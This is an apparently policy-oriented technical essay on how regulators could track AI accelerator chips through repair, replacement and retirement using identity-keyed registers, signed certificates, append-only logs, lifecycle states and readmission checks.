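Suppose an operator registers a server's eight chips under their board serial numbers, B1 to B8. The chips' device identity keys are K1 to K8. A power component on board B3 fails. A repair depot moves the chip with key K3 to a new board, B9, scraps B3 and returns the unit. The operator marks B3 as failed and adds B9 to the register.

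The register now lists nine chips, but only eight exist. If all eight attest in the next round, R − A is 9 − 8 = 1, so one chip seems to be missing. When the verifier asks what happened to it, the operator can produce only a scrapped board. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as working until its destruction has been certified. The operator would therefore have to account for the destruction of a chip that was running in its cluster.

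A register keyed on board serial numbers counts a chip again each time a repair moves it to a new board. If a depot had moved the chips from all 9,500 of Titan's replaced cards to new boards and returned them to service, the register would have listed 28,188 GPUs in a machine that held 18,688.

A dishonest operator would prefer the opposite error. It could have chip K3 on board B3 replaced with a new chip, K9, then keep K3 and report an ordinary board repair. The register would still show eight boards, but the operator would have nine chips. If K3 later attested from another building, the verifier could recognise it only if the register held K3's key.

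Indexing the register by device identity key fixes both errors. The register has the same eight keys before and after K3 moves to board B9. When K9 replaces K3 on B3, the register shows a new chip and a missing one.

The register also needs the serial number on the board's label, because a failed chip can't sign anything and an inspector may have only the label to go by. Somebody has to record the key and serial number together while the chip still works. NVIDIA's attestation results don't include the serial number, so a remote verifier would have to get it from software on the operator's server. The vendor could supply a more trustworthy record by pairing the two at the factory, and a depot could update that record after a repair.

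### Platform certificates and their deltas

A standard for signed records of this kind already exists for whole machines. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, defines a platform certificate as a signed statement that a particular machine contains one or more specific roots of trust and a specific set of components. The certificate can list each component's manufacturer, model and serial number. The current version of the standard, 2.1, dates from January 2026. An earlier version, the *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), describes a company that knows its machines' serial numbers and uses the certificates to match each machine to its TPM's key certificates.

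If an integrator or reseller later changes a component, it can issue a delta certificate, which refers to the original certificate and lists only what has been added, modified or removed. Later deltas can each build on the one before, so a verifier can follow the chain to determine the machine's current components. The 2020 version requires every delta to keep the machine's serial number. It forbids a delta if the TPM has been replaced, and treats the replacement as a reason to revoke the original certificate.

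In the example above, a delta for the server would remove board B3 and add B9. The server's own serial number has not changed, so the format fits. On its own, though, this delta would not show that chip K3 had been on both boards.

The 2020 version offers a way around this by letting an entry in the component list refer to a platform certificate for the component itself. Each board could have a certificate that ties its serial number to its chip's device identity key. After moving K3, the depot could not amend B3's certificate with a delta, because a delta must keep the same serial number. It would issue a new certificate for B9 that names K3. Both certificates would then contain the same key, so a register that held them would show one chip. If the depot put K9 on B3 instead, the serial number would stay the same but the root of trust would change. By analogy with the rule for TPMs, that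 would also require a new certificate.

These certificates are only as reliable as whoever signs them. Under version 2.1, any entity can issue one, and the verifier decides which issuers to trust. A delta certificate signed by the operator is only the operator's account of the repair, so a regulator would probably want the depot's signature. It is unclear whether any vendor issues platform certificates for individual accelerator boards. Component serial numbers are optional, so a regulator that wanted to track boards this way would have to require them.

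## Recording a chip's state when it leaves

A verifier can use a register indexed by device identity key to see which chip has stopped responding, but someone still has to record why. That record can be kept in the register, in the status of the chip's certificate, or in fuses on the chip. Vendors and standards bodies have published designs for the certificate and the fuses. Nobody seems to have published one for a register that follows chips through repair, so the register states, time limits and log entries below are illustrations.

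### Seven states for the register

A workable register probably needs at least these:

- In service: the chip is in its declared place and answers attestation requests on schedule.
- Suspended: the chip has stopped answering, or the operator has stopped using it, but it is still in its slot.
- In repair: a technician is working on the chip or has removed it, and the operator still holds it.
- With vendor: the vendor or its depot has signed for the chip.
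- Retired: the operator has withdrawn the chip for good and named whoever holds it now. It may still work.
- Destroyed: someone other than the operator has certified that the chip can never work again.
- Missing: the chip doesn't answer and no current entry explains why.

The verifier marks a chip as missing when it стays in a temporary state for too long, so each temporary state needs a time limit. No one has to report the chip. Delta's operators sometimes took 48 hours to return a node to service, so three days is a fair limit for a suspended chip. The limits of two weeks for a repair and 90 days for a vendor return are guesses. Setting better limits would require data on repair times, which operators rarely release.

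The recorded states divide the R − A chips that attestation leaves unexplained by status. If a register lists 1,000 chips and 985 attest, the other 15 might be six with the vendor, four suspended, two in repair, two retired and one missing. The verifier can look for the missing chip first, then ask the vendor to confirm that it has the six.

### Who signs each change

An operator that wants to hide a working chip has a reason to record it as broken, so the operator's signature alone should be enough only for changes to the record that expire soon. When a chip changes hands, the party receiving it should sign, because that party becomes responsible for it.

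| Change | Who signs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In service → suspended | Operator | Error log, and the verifier's own record of the last answer |
| Suspended → in service | Verifier | Fresh answer from the same key |
| Suspended → in repair | Operator | Repair ticket with board serial number and slot |
| In repair → with vendor | Vendor | Receipt with the serial number, and a signed answer if the chip can still give one |
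| With vendor → in repair | Operator | Receipt for the returned unit, and the vendor's list of changed parts |
| In repair → in service | Verifier | Fresh answer and readmission checks |
| With vendor → retired | Vendor | Record of the replacement sent and of who holds the old chip |
| Any working or repair state → retired | Operator and new holder | Transfer record |
| Retired → in service | New owner and verifier | Transfer record and readmission checks |
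| Retired or with vendor → destroyed | Independent witness | Destruction certificate |
| Any state except destroyed → missing | Verifier | Expired time limit, or a holder who cannot produce the chip |
| Missing → any other state | Verifier | Fresh answer or an inspector's report |

Under these rules, a chip in the post is still "in repair", and the two-week limit keeps running until the vendor signs for it. If the carrier loses the parcel, the chip counts as missing. This is hard on an honest operator, but it gives every operator a reason to follow up on the receipt.

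The vendor's signature is stronger evidence than the operator's, but the vendor isn't neutral either, because it may not want to upset a customer that buys tens of thousands of chips. An auditor could occasionally visit the depot and compare the chips on its shelves with its receipts.

A chip recorded as "destroyed" cannot be moved to any other status. If its key later signs a fresh answer, either the entry is false or somebody has extracted the key.

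### An append-only log

An append-only log keeps every entry and records corrections as new ones. A register that held only the current state would let an operator change "in service" to "retired" just before an inspection without leaving a trace.

The log relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *Eₙ* is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

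*hₙ = H(Eₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

If the operator edits entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 4. Correcting entry 4 would change that entry's hash too, so the operator would have to rewrite every later entry. It can't do this past an entry that the vendor or verifier has signed, because it can't forge their signatures on the new hashes.

The operator could still rebuild any entries at the end of the log that nobody else has signed. To prevent this, the operator can send the latest hash to the verifier at every attestation round. If all the chips in a cluster share a log, one hash of perhaps 32 bytes is enough for the whole cluster. The operator might also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each verifier, but the verifiers would notice when they compared hashes.

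Regular hashes also establish the latest date on which each entry could have been written. That would help with the random draws in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. If the authorities received the latest hash before the draw, the owner cannot later add a failure dated before that hash.

The log doesn't prevent false entries. If an operator records a working chip as broken, the hashes will always match. They also can't reveal an event that the operator never entered.

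### One chip from failure to return

The chip with key K3, on board B3, fails on Tuesday 3 March. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters.

| No. | Date and time | What happened | State | Signer | Previous hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 15:05 | K3 missed the 15:00 round; the driver log shows a lost connection | Suspended | Operator | 9f02 |
| 2 | 4 March, 10:20 | Reseating failed; a technician removed B3 from slot 3 | In repair | Operator | 41c7 |
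| 3 | 9 March, 16:00 | Operator handed B3 to a carrier | In repair | Operator | d80a |
| 4 | 12 March, 09:30 | Depot received B3, powered it on a test bench and had K3 sign a challenge | With vendor | Vendor | 6be5 |
| 5 | 2 April, 14:10 | Depot moved K3 to board B9 and scrapped B3 | With vendor | Vendor | 13f9 |
| 6 | 7 April, 11:45 | Operator received B9 and put it in slot 3 | In repair | Operator | c26d |
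| 7 | 8 April, 11:00 | K3 answered from B9 and passed the readmission checks | In service | Verifier | 70be |

K3 last responded at 14:00 on 3 March and then missed 860 hourly rounds in a row. For just under nine days of that gap, the verifier could rely only on the operator's statements, until K3 itself signed something at the depot (entry 4). If the depot had been unable to power the board, it could have confirmed only the serial number on the label, and linking that number to K3 would have required an earlier record that paired the two.

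If entry 2 were false and K3 were already running in another building, the log would look normal at first. But the two-week limit would expire on 18 March, and K3 would then be marked missing unless the operator could get a vendor or a new holder to sign for it. The operator would have hidden the chip for two weeks, or longer with an accomplice.

If the vendor had kept K3 and sent back a new chip, K9, the last entry in K3's history would be the vendor's record of its retirement or a witness's record of its destruction. The first entry in K9's history would refer to that record.

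### Good, on hold and revoked

A cloud customer may never look at a regulator's register, but its verifier does check the chip's certificate. Nobody can edit copies of a certificate already in circulation, so the issuer has to publish its status separately. The conventional method, described in a book chapter on Safari Books Online, is a signed list of all revoked certificates that the issuer updates periodically. NVIDIA's online status service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead. NVIDIA's API documentation shows the exchange:

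1. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, along with hashes of the issuer's name and key. It can add a nonce.
2. The service replies that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The reply includes the time and the period for which it is valid.
3. The service signs the reply, and the verifier checks that signature.

The documentation's sample reply is valid for 24 hours, and the sample command turns the nonce off. Without a nonce, someone who controls the connection could replay a "good" reply until it expired, even after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's attestation results include a field for whether the nonce in the status reply matched, so a verifier can rule this out by checking that field. Some verifiers, including the on-premises product in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, also store replies, so a change in status may reach them late.

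A certificate on hold gets the reply "revoked", with a reason code to show that the issuer may reverse the decision. NVIDIA's results have a field for the reason, and they carry a separate warning when the reason is "CERT_HOLD". Version 2.0 of the results had the warning but no field for the reason. It is unclear from the list of claims whether a hold alone makes the overall result fail.

If a certificate is revoked outright, NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. The remote verification service has separate error codes for revoked and unknown certificates, and it returns an empty claim with its error codes. That is enough for a customer who only wants to avoid bad chips, but a regulator would also want to know which chip had turned up. Because an empty claim has no device identifier, the regulator's verifier should save the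 certificates that came with the report.

Of the five certificates, the device identity certificate is the most suitable one to revoke for a single chip. Revoking the attestation certificate would achieve little, because the chip's device identity key can sign a new one after a firmware change. Revoking the model or provisioner certificate would affect many chips. NVIDIA's certificate authority controls the status of the device identity certificate, so an operator or regulator that wanted a hold would have to ask the company.

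It is unclear whether NVIDIA already places a hold on a GPU's certificate when the GPU comes back under an RMA, or revokes the certificate when an owner retires the GPU. Its attestation documentation describes how to react to a revoked certificate but doesn't mention either event as a trigger. Such a rule would belong in the separate certificate policies of NVIDIA's Device Identity Services, which runs the certificate system. Revoking the credentials of a device that has malfunctioned or left service is ordinary practice elsewhere, according to the chapter on Safari Books Online. A regulator shouldn't assume that GPU vendors do the same, but it could require them to as a condition of sale or of their export licence.

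### OpenTitan's return and scrap states

Some chips can record that they have left service. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines states that the chip stores in one-time programmable memory, where it can write a new state but never restore an old one. A chip in normal use is in the PROD state, with its debug functions off. From PROD, it can move to other states, including RMA and SCRAP.

To put a chip into RMA, someone has to present a secret token that is unique to that chip and controlled by its maker. The hardware then erases everything the owner stored in the chip's flash memory, verifies the erasure, burns the new state into the fuses and waits for a reboot. After the reboot, the chip's test and debug functions are open, so the maker can find out what went wrong.

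A chip in RMA also cannot produce the keys it had in PROD, because OpenTitan's hardware uses the current state when it derives keys. The designers did this to stop the maker from putting a customer's chip into RMA and then impersonating the customer. It also means a verifier will never again see a valid signature from the chip's production keys.

OpenTitan's RMA state is irreversible, and a chip can move from it only to SCRAP. It suits a chip going to a laboratory for analysis rather than an ordinary vendor return, where the operator hopes to get the chip back. If K3 had entered RMA, the depot could not have returned it to the cluster on a new board. Makers can also ship a chip in PROD_END, which works like PROD but never allows RMA.

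SCRAP disables everything, including the processor, except a test port through which someone can read the state. It is also irreversible and needs neither a token nor the owner's consent, so anyone who can reach the chip's lifecycle controller can disable a working chip. That would suit a regulator overseeing a disposal, but it would worry an operator with disgruntled staff.

OpenTitan is a root of trust, not an accelerator, so disabling it stops the accelerator only if the accelerator is designed not to start without it. Otherwise the chip would still be able to compute but no longer be able to attest, which is the opposite of what a regulator wants.

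Accelerators may gain similar states through Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) includes a lifecycle controller and requires the hardware to change states without firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance, one of the project's aims is to let the platform's owner authorise these changes, whereas in OpenTitan the maker controls the RMA token.

Makers of other kinds of chip already sell chips with these states. Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF54H20 SoC lifecycle states* describes an embedded processor with one state for analysing returned units and another, called DISCARDED, that permanently disables the chip. The chip erases its stored assets when it enters either state. NVIDIA's BlueField networking devices also have a lifecycle state, which operators can read with a command NVIDIA provides, and one possible value is RMA. But a BlueField in the secured production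 state isn't supposed to be able to change state, so it is unclear when a returned device would show RMA. NVIDIA's attestation results for GPUs show whether debugging and secure boot are on but don't include a lifecycle state.

### Arm's decommissioned state

Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) is a family of security specifications for chips and devices. Its security model (PSA Certified, 2023) includes a "decommissioned" state, which a device enters through a reset. The device's secrets must then become permanently inaccessible, and it can no longer attest. Public identifiers may remain readable, so someone could still identify the device.

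A device can leave this state only through a full factory reset, if the hardware supports one. The maker can then provision it again with new secrets, after which it counts as a new device and must be indistinguishable from one. In a register, the old identity would disappear and a new one would appear, much as if the vendor had swapped the chip. Under the model, the management system should therefore revoke the old identity even when a factory reset is possible.

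A repair can also force a device into the decommissioned state. The model distinguishes debugging that leaves the root of trust intact from debugging that may have compromised it. If a device cannot protect its secrets while a technician debugs the root of trust, it must first make them permanently inaccessible, and the only valid next state is decommissioned. A depot could therefore end such a device's identity by debugging its root of trust, even if the chip turned out to be fine.

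*Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, by Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, makes a chip's lifecycle state a mandatory field in Arm's attestation format. The field is a 16-bit number whose upper half gives the main state, and values from 0x6000 to 0x60ff mean decommissioned. Makers can define the lower half themselves, so they could use it to add substates.

The decommissioned value is of little use to a remote verifier, though. Tschofenig and colleagues write that a verifier can trust reports only from a device in normal secured operation or in a debug mode that doesn't affect the root of trust. A properly decommissioned device has no access to its signing key, so it can't sign a report saying that it has been decommissioned. A remote verifier can't distinguish it from a chip that is broken or unplugged.

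The same limit applies to OpenTitan's SCRAP state. Someone has to connect to the chip to read the state, and the chip doesn't sign what it returns through the port, so a fake board could presumably return the same value. The reading is useful to an inspector who is holding the chip and trusts the equipment, but it adds little to a report that an operator sends in.

### Whether a broken chip can still change state

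A chip needs some working hardware to change its lifecycle state. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the lifecycle controller must first read the current state from the fuses when the chip powers up. A request can then come from software or through the test port, so the change is possible even if the processor is dead. The controller counts the attempt, checks the token if the change needs one, and burns the new state into the fuses.

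Several faults can interrupt the move to RMA. OpenTitan's register documentation lists separate controller error flags for a fuse memory failure and for a failed flash erasure before RMA. The fuse memory also needs a stable clock to burn reliably. A chip in the early test states or in RMA can use an external clock, but OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* notes that a chip in a production state (PROD) ignores that setting. A chip whose internal clock has failed in the field may therefore be stuck in PROD.

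The table applies those rules to some likely faults. Its entries are inferences from the design, not test results.

| Fault | Can it enter RMA? | Can it enter SCRAP? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units or main processor dead, root of trust working | Yes, with the token | Yes |
| Flash memory will not erase | No | Yes |
| Internal clock unstable | Probably not | Probably not |
| Fuse memory cannot take new data | No | No |
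| No power reaches the chip | No | No |
| Stored state corrupted | No | No, but already disabled |

The last row refers to OpenTitan's INVALID state. Any stored value that matches no defined state counts as INVALID, whether damage or an attack caused it. The chip then shuts down all functions, as in SCRAP. Nobody can request the INVALID state. The design also allows only 24 attempts to change state, mainly to stop people guessing tokens, so someone who uses them all can lock a chip into its current state.

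The row about power matters most for repairs. A chip on a board with a failed power component, like many of Titan's, can't burn a fuse until someone fixes the board or moves the chip. Its fuses still hold PROD, and its key will work again as soon as it has power. A rule that every failed chip must enter SCRAP before it leaves the building would not work for these chips, which are the easiest to revive.

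An inspector should also restart a chip before reading its state, because a security alarm can put an OpenTitan chip into a temporary condition that behaves like SCRAP until the next power cycle.

### Which chips to revoke

If a regulator had the vendor revoke every chip that an operator reports as failed, the policy would mostly affect sound hardware. More than half of the GPUs that Oak Ridge replaced in Titan's bad years had no recorded failure of either main type. Revoking all of them would have barred thousands of apparently working chips from any attested cluster and left refurbishers with little reason to buy them. Operators might also stop reporting faults promptly if each report cost them a chip's resale value.

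If every certificate is instead left valid, a customer who checks a retired chip would get the same "good" answer as before, because neither the certificate nor NVIDIA's attestation results show that its last operator retired it. Someone could then run the chip in an undeclared building, and it would still look like an ordinary cloud GPU.

A hold seems better for most chips. It makes more sense to request it when a chip leaves the building than every time a chip is suspended, and to lift it when the repaired chip passes readmission. On Delta, the expected time to recover a node was 0.3 hours, while NVIDIA's sample status reply lasts 24 hours, so a hold on every suspended chip would often reach verifiers after the fault had cleared. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, annual removal rates of 0.45% to 1% would mean 450 to 1,000 holds a year, or up to about three a day. Titan's worst rate would mean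 over 90 a day, which only an automated system could handle.

For a retired chip, the hold could stay in place until a new owner registers it. Somebody must be able to lift the hold if the seller has gone out of business, or good chips will be scrapped. Outright revocation then applies to chips with stolen keys and chips that a witness has certified as destroyed. Revoking a destroyed chip does no harm, and it catches chips whose certificates of destruction are false.

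This gives the vendor a lot of power over its customers' hardware. Foreign operators especially may not accept that an American company can suspend their chips. One alternative is to leave the manufacturer's certificate in place and issue a second one that admits the chip to a particular cluster. The OPC Foundation, which sets standards for industrial equipment, takes roughly this approach. Under its *Decommissioning*, a device loses its sensitive data and its permissions on the owner's network but keeps its identity certificates, so an owner who decommissions it by mistake can enrol it again. Owners who want to prevent re-enrolment can physically destroy the part that holds the keys.

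In Microsoft's Azure service for connected devices, revoking a device invalidates every operational certificate the service has issued to it, and the device has to go through provisioning again to get a new one. Other devices are unaffected.

The Open Compute Project describes a similar scheme for data-centre devices, in which owners and tenants can issue their own identity certificates. Such a certificate stops working if the owner's configuration or the device's early firmware changes, and works again if the change is reversed. A depot that loaded its own firmware would therefore suspend the certificate without anyone else having to act. Withdrawing a certificate permanently still requires a revocation list or something like it.

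With a second certificate, a refurbisher gets a chip whose manufacturer-issued identity is clean, and the old cluster can refuse the chip. But a customer elsewhere who checks only the manufacturer's certificate chain would still accept a retired chip. The regulator would have to get cloud customers to check the second certificate too, and those customers have no reason of their own to care where a chip used to be.

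## Readmitting a repaired or replacement chip

A legitimate repair can make a working chip fail attestation. On some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, the diagnostics performed before a GPU is returned to the vendor can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by burning fuses. The GPU then works normally, so the operator can keep it. But the burnt fuses change the chip's measured configuration, and the reference values for older drivers don't account for that change.

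NVIDIA's advisory about the problem lists five affected driver versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Versions 550.127.05 and later accept the repaired chips. The range in the advisory's title stops at 550.90.12, so an operator who read only the title would not learn that 550.113 is also affected.

### Why a driver update fixes a hardware mismatch

The GPU signs measurements of its fuses as well as its firmware, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service also lists fixed hardware settings among a GPU's measurements. NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each driver and each version of the GPU's start-up firmware. A driver built before NVIDIA allowed for the repair therefore has no reference value that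 a repaired chip can match.

For measurement mismatches in general, NVIDIA advises users to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, then stop using the device if the check still fails. A reset can't restore a fuse burnt during repair, so an operator who followed this advice would withdraw a sound chip.

The advisory recommends upgrading the driver. Users who see failures before they upgrade can refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that the cause is a known hardware change. The advisory is weak evidence, though, because it shows that a harmless explanation exists but not that it applies to a particular chip. Someone who had altered a chip could point to the same advisory. Rerunning the check with a newer driver is a much better test.

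If a verifier keeps the old reference values, its staff may learn to ignore alarms. In a cluster of 1,000 chips where 20 have had the memory repair and one has been altered, hourly attestation would raise 504 alarms a day, 480 of them false.

Knowing which measurement failed would help. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's remote attestation results lists the mismatched measurements with their actual and expected values, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 report only success or failure. Even the version 1.0 list is hard to interpret. The sample file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives measurements generic names such as "Measurement_0", which don't indicate what part of the chip each measurement covers.

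### Reference values for repaired hardware

A vendor could publish several acceptable values for the same measurement. NVIDIA's sample file has a field called "alternatives" for each measurement, which suggests that the format allows this. The list could get long, though, because the measurements are hashes. Similar configurations don't have similar hashes, so a verifier needs the exact value for each configuration it will accept. A hypothetical chip with 40 memory channels has 40 configurations with one channel off and 780 with two off. It is unclear how NVIDIA's newer drivers handle this.

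The verifier could also skip measurements that vary. NVIDIA (2026) recommends that verifiers do this for the separate security chips on some of its boards by ignoring any measurement without a reference value. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes publishing only the values that stay the same across machines and configurations. This avoids false alarms, but an attacker can then change anything the verifier ignores.

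A more precise option is a reference value for one particular chip. The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for reference values, can describe a class of devices, a group or a single device, and it lets an endorser add information about a device later. A vendor could use it to state that the chip with key K3 now has one memory channel off. That chip would then fail attestation if it came back with two channels off, and so would any other chip with one channel off and no such statement. No vendor appears to publish reference values for individual accelerators.

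### The readmission steps

Nobody seems to have published a readmission procedure for attested accelerators. The one below is an illustration that uses mostly existing checks:

1. Match the identity. The chip signs a fresh challenge, and the verifier finds its device identity key and the entry for its departure in the register. The attestation key may be new if the firmware has changed. If the device identity key itself is new, the chip is a replacement.
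2. Check the certificate's status. A hold from when the chip left is expected, but any other reason for revocation stops the process.
3. Take fresh measurements. The operator restarts the chip first, because some of the measurements describe how the hardware started up.
4. Compare the measurements with the declared repair.
5. Test whether the chip works.
6. Issue any new owner credential, and ask the vendor to lift the hold.
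7. Close the departure entry once the chip passes an ordinary attestation round. The verifier signs the change to "in service" in the register's state table.

Outdated stored data can cause problems in steps 2 to 4. NVIDIA's on-premises verifier keeps copies of reference values and certificate replies. It should refresh both before readmission, or it could reject a repaired chip for which NVIDIA has already published a new reference value.

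Step 4 also checks the depot's account of the repair. If the depot reports that it switched off a memory channel but the hardware measurements haven't changed, it may not have made the repair. If it reports replacing only a power component but the measurements have changed, the verifier should ask why. Both checks require the chip's last good report from before the failure, so the verifier should keep the latest good report for every chip.

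GPU measurements don't cover the whole server. The forum thread's original poster loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs on the host processor, and the GPU still passed attestation. If a technician has reinstalled or replaced the server, the verifier needs an attestation from the server too.

The function test matters because a chip can attest as long as its security processor works, even if many of its arithmetic units are dead. A natural choice is to repeat the test that justified the return. In NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, the company's Field Diagnostic tool decides whether a GPU qualifies. For memory faults, it checks a flag that the GPU sets when it can no longer safely replace bad memory rows with spares. Any of these events sets the flag:

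- An uncorrectable error requires a spare row in a memory bank that has already used eight.
- An uncorrectable error occurs in a row that the GPU has already replaced.
- Uncorrectable errors have used up 512 spare rows across the GPU.

Administrators can read the flag through NVIDIA's ordinary software or a separate management connection. If a chip went out for repair because of this flag and returns with it still set, the depot probably hasn't fixed the fault.

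Some newer chips can be repaired without leaving the server. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* describes how certain Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can swap in a spare memory channel or cache slice. When a memory bank has already had two rows replaced, the next uncorrectable error there triggers a channel swap if a spare is available. The system logs code XID 160, and the swap takes effect after a reboot. It is unclear whether the swap changes the chip's measurements. If it does, the verifier will detect a mismatch from a chip with no departure entry, so the register should let operators report repairs made in place. The chip could then start at step 2.

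### Heartbeats

The first four steps show that a chip has the right key and reports an acceptable configuration. They can't rule out that someone copied the key while the chip was away, because anyone with the key can sign a convincing report. The verifier should therefore assume that someone could have tampered with the chip each time it was away.

Researchers have built protocols around this idea for small networked devices, such as sensors and factory controllers. One is *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016), short for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks". The paper assumes that an attacker must disconnect a device for some minimum time to extract its secrets, and it cites estimates of several hours to weeks for attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

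In DARPA, the devices watch one another:

1. At regular intervals, each device signs a message with its identity and the current time, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its neighbours.
2. The neighbours check the signature and the time, log the heartbeat and pass it on.
3. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive within a short window, the other devices record its sender as absent.
4. The verifier later collects the logs and looks for gaps.

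The interval has to be short enough that an attacker can't finish between two heartbeats. If *t* is the interval, *d* the largest difference between any two clocks, *m* the longest time a message takes to cross the network and *T* the minimum time for an attack, the protocol requires

*T > t + 2d + m*

In a simulated network of 1,000 devices, one round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds. If an attack takes at least four hours, hourly heartbeats would be more than frequent enough.

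If every log is complete, no device was absent long enough for an attack of the assumed kind. A gap could mean an attack, a lost message or a broken device. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms to avoid missing an attack. Their assumptions exclude attacks that read a key from a running chip's power use or radiation, which can take from a few minutes to a day.

A data centre may not need its chips to monitor one another, because an outside verifier can challenge each one directly. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking many devices together and finds that they detect physical capture through heartbeats, frequent attestation or frequent changes of a shared secret. A verifier that challenges every chip once an hour is already using frequent attestation.

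One advantage of changing the secret is that an absent device loses access automatically. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a protocol in which one device issues a new secret each period. The other devices must prove that they have the current secret before they can receive the next one. A device that is offline for a whole period misses a secret and can't get any later ones. The period can be at most half the minimum attack time, because each device stores two secrets at a time and an attacker could extract both.

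The network's operator can enrol a device at any time by giving it the current secret. For a repaired chip, this secret could serve as the new owner credential in step 6. The chip couldn't rejoin just by reconnecting, because someone would have to decide to let it back in.

### Why a time limit can't tell repair from tampering

Heartbeat protocols suit devices that should never be offline for long, but a chip under repair is always offline. In the earlier example, K3 was legitimately away for 861 hours, or almost 36 days. The attacks that Ibrahim and colleagues describe can take only a few hours. A four-hour limit on absences would flag K3 and every other vendor return. A 40-day limit would accommodate K3's repair but also let through an attacker who needed a month.

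No intermediate time limit solves this, because a chip can be both repaired and attacked during the same absence. A dishonest operator could copy a chip's key before the carrier arrived to take it for a real repair. A chip that returns within the register's time limits therefore needs the same checks as one that is late.

The verifier's label for a silent chip also matters. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer treat a device as compromised if it stays unreachable for too long. *PADS* (2018), a protocol for networks of moving devices, labels an unreachable device "unknown" and reserves "compromised" for one whose response shows the wrong software. The *PADS* approach seems better for accelerators, since most silent chips are probably just broken.

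Ibrahim and colleagues also assume a different adversary. They trust the party that runs the network and worry about outsiders who capture some of its devices. They say no protocol can deal with an attacker who captures all of them. A regulator's adversary may be the operator, who has physical access to every chip in the building. An outside verifier could challenge the chips directly instead of relying on their logs of one another, but this wouldn't detect a copied key either.

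### What inspection and seals add

Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that physical protection is practical for their networks, because they consider guarded perimeters, alarm sensors and protective containers expensive and too restrictive for devices that move. These objections are weaker for accelerators, which are themselves expensive and stay in one rack for most of their service life.

A numbered, tamper-evident seal could help with the trips to and from the depot. K3 spent about 169 of its 861 hours with the operator, 509 at the depot and 183 in transit or waiting to be shipped. If the depot sealed the package after its final test and an inspector found the seal intact on arrival, the verifier would have good evidence that nobody had access to the chip on the way back. The inspector could then watch the technician install the chip, which would cover most of the remaining gap.

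Seals reveal less about the start of a chip's absence. The operator had K3 for 146 hours between its last response and the carrier's arrival, and a seal applied afterwards cannot show what happened in that time. An inspector could seal each failed chip in its slot, but would have to get there quickly. Requiring shipment within a day or two of removal might be easier, and would reduce the opportunity for tampering without eliminating it.

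Inspectors can also examine returned chips for opened packages, added components and altered labels. If they inspect each returned chip with probability 10% and recognise every altered one, they will catch at least one of *n* altered chips with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one chip and about 90% for 22. But an attacker who read the key from the chip's power use may have left no mark, so against that attack the regulator has to rely on the chip's own defences and on noticing the copied key if someone uses it.

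### Replacement chips

A replacement chip arrives with a new device identity key, so it has no departure entry of its own. The verifier should ask the vendor for a signed statement that links the new chip to the one it replaces, then run the checks on certificate status, measurements and function. The new certificate's status should be "good" from the start.

The verifier should also search the whole register for the new key, because a vendor might send a refurbished chip that another operator returned months ago. The key would then already be listed, perhaps as "with vendor", and the verifier should move the existing entry to the new owner.

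Admitting K9 as a replacement for K3 doesn't show what happened to K3, so K3's entry has to stay open until someone other than the operator accounts for the old chip, with proof that the operator handed it over or that a witness saw it destroyed. This matters most when a vendor ships the replacement before getting the old chip back, because the operator then has both chips for a while.

Each replacement record should cite exactly one removal, and no two should cite the same one. Otherwise an operator could use one real failure to explain several new chips. Buying extra chips may be legal, but the operator should register them as additions.

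### Ten removals, six returns and four replacements

A cluster starts the quarter with 1,000 chips, all of which attest. Technicians remove ten. The vendor repairs and returns six and replaces the other four with new chips.

Two of the six come back on new boards, but their keys match, so they still count as returns. A third has had a memory channel switched off, and it fails attestation because its server runs driver 550.90.07. The verifier leaves that chip's entry open until the operator upgrades the driver to 550.127.05 and the chip passes.

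| Event | Keys on the register (R) | Chips attesting (A) | R − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the quarter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ten chips removed | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Five repaired chips readmitted | 1,000 | 995 | 5 |
| Sixth readmitted after the driver upgrade | 1,000 | 996 | 4 |
| Four replacements admitted | 1,004 | 1,000 | 4 |

Six of the ten removed chips have returned and four replacements have taken the remaining places, so every slot is full again. The register has 1,004 keys, however, and four of them belong to chips that are somewhere else. Full slots don't account for those four chips, though the operator might argue that the returns and replacements cancel out the removals.

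The vendor has signed for three of the four chips. The operator says it threw the fourth away but has no receipt, so the verifier marks that chip as missing. A witness later certifies that the vendor destroyed two of its three chips, and the vendor repairs the other and sells it to another registered operator. The verifier can then close the entries for the two destroyed chips and transfer the entry for the repaired one, which leaves the original operator with one missing chip to explain.

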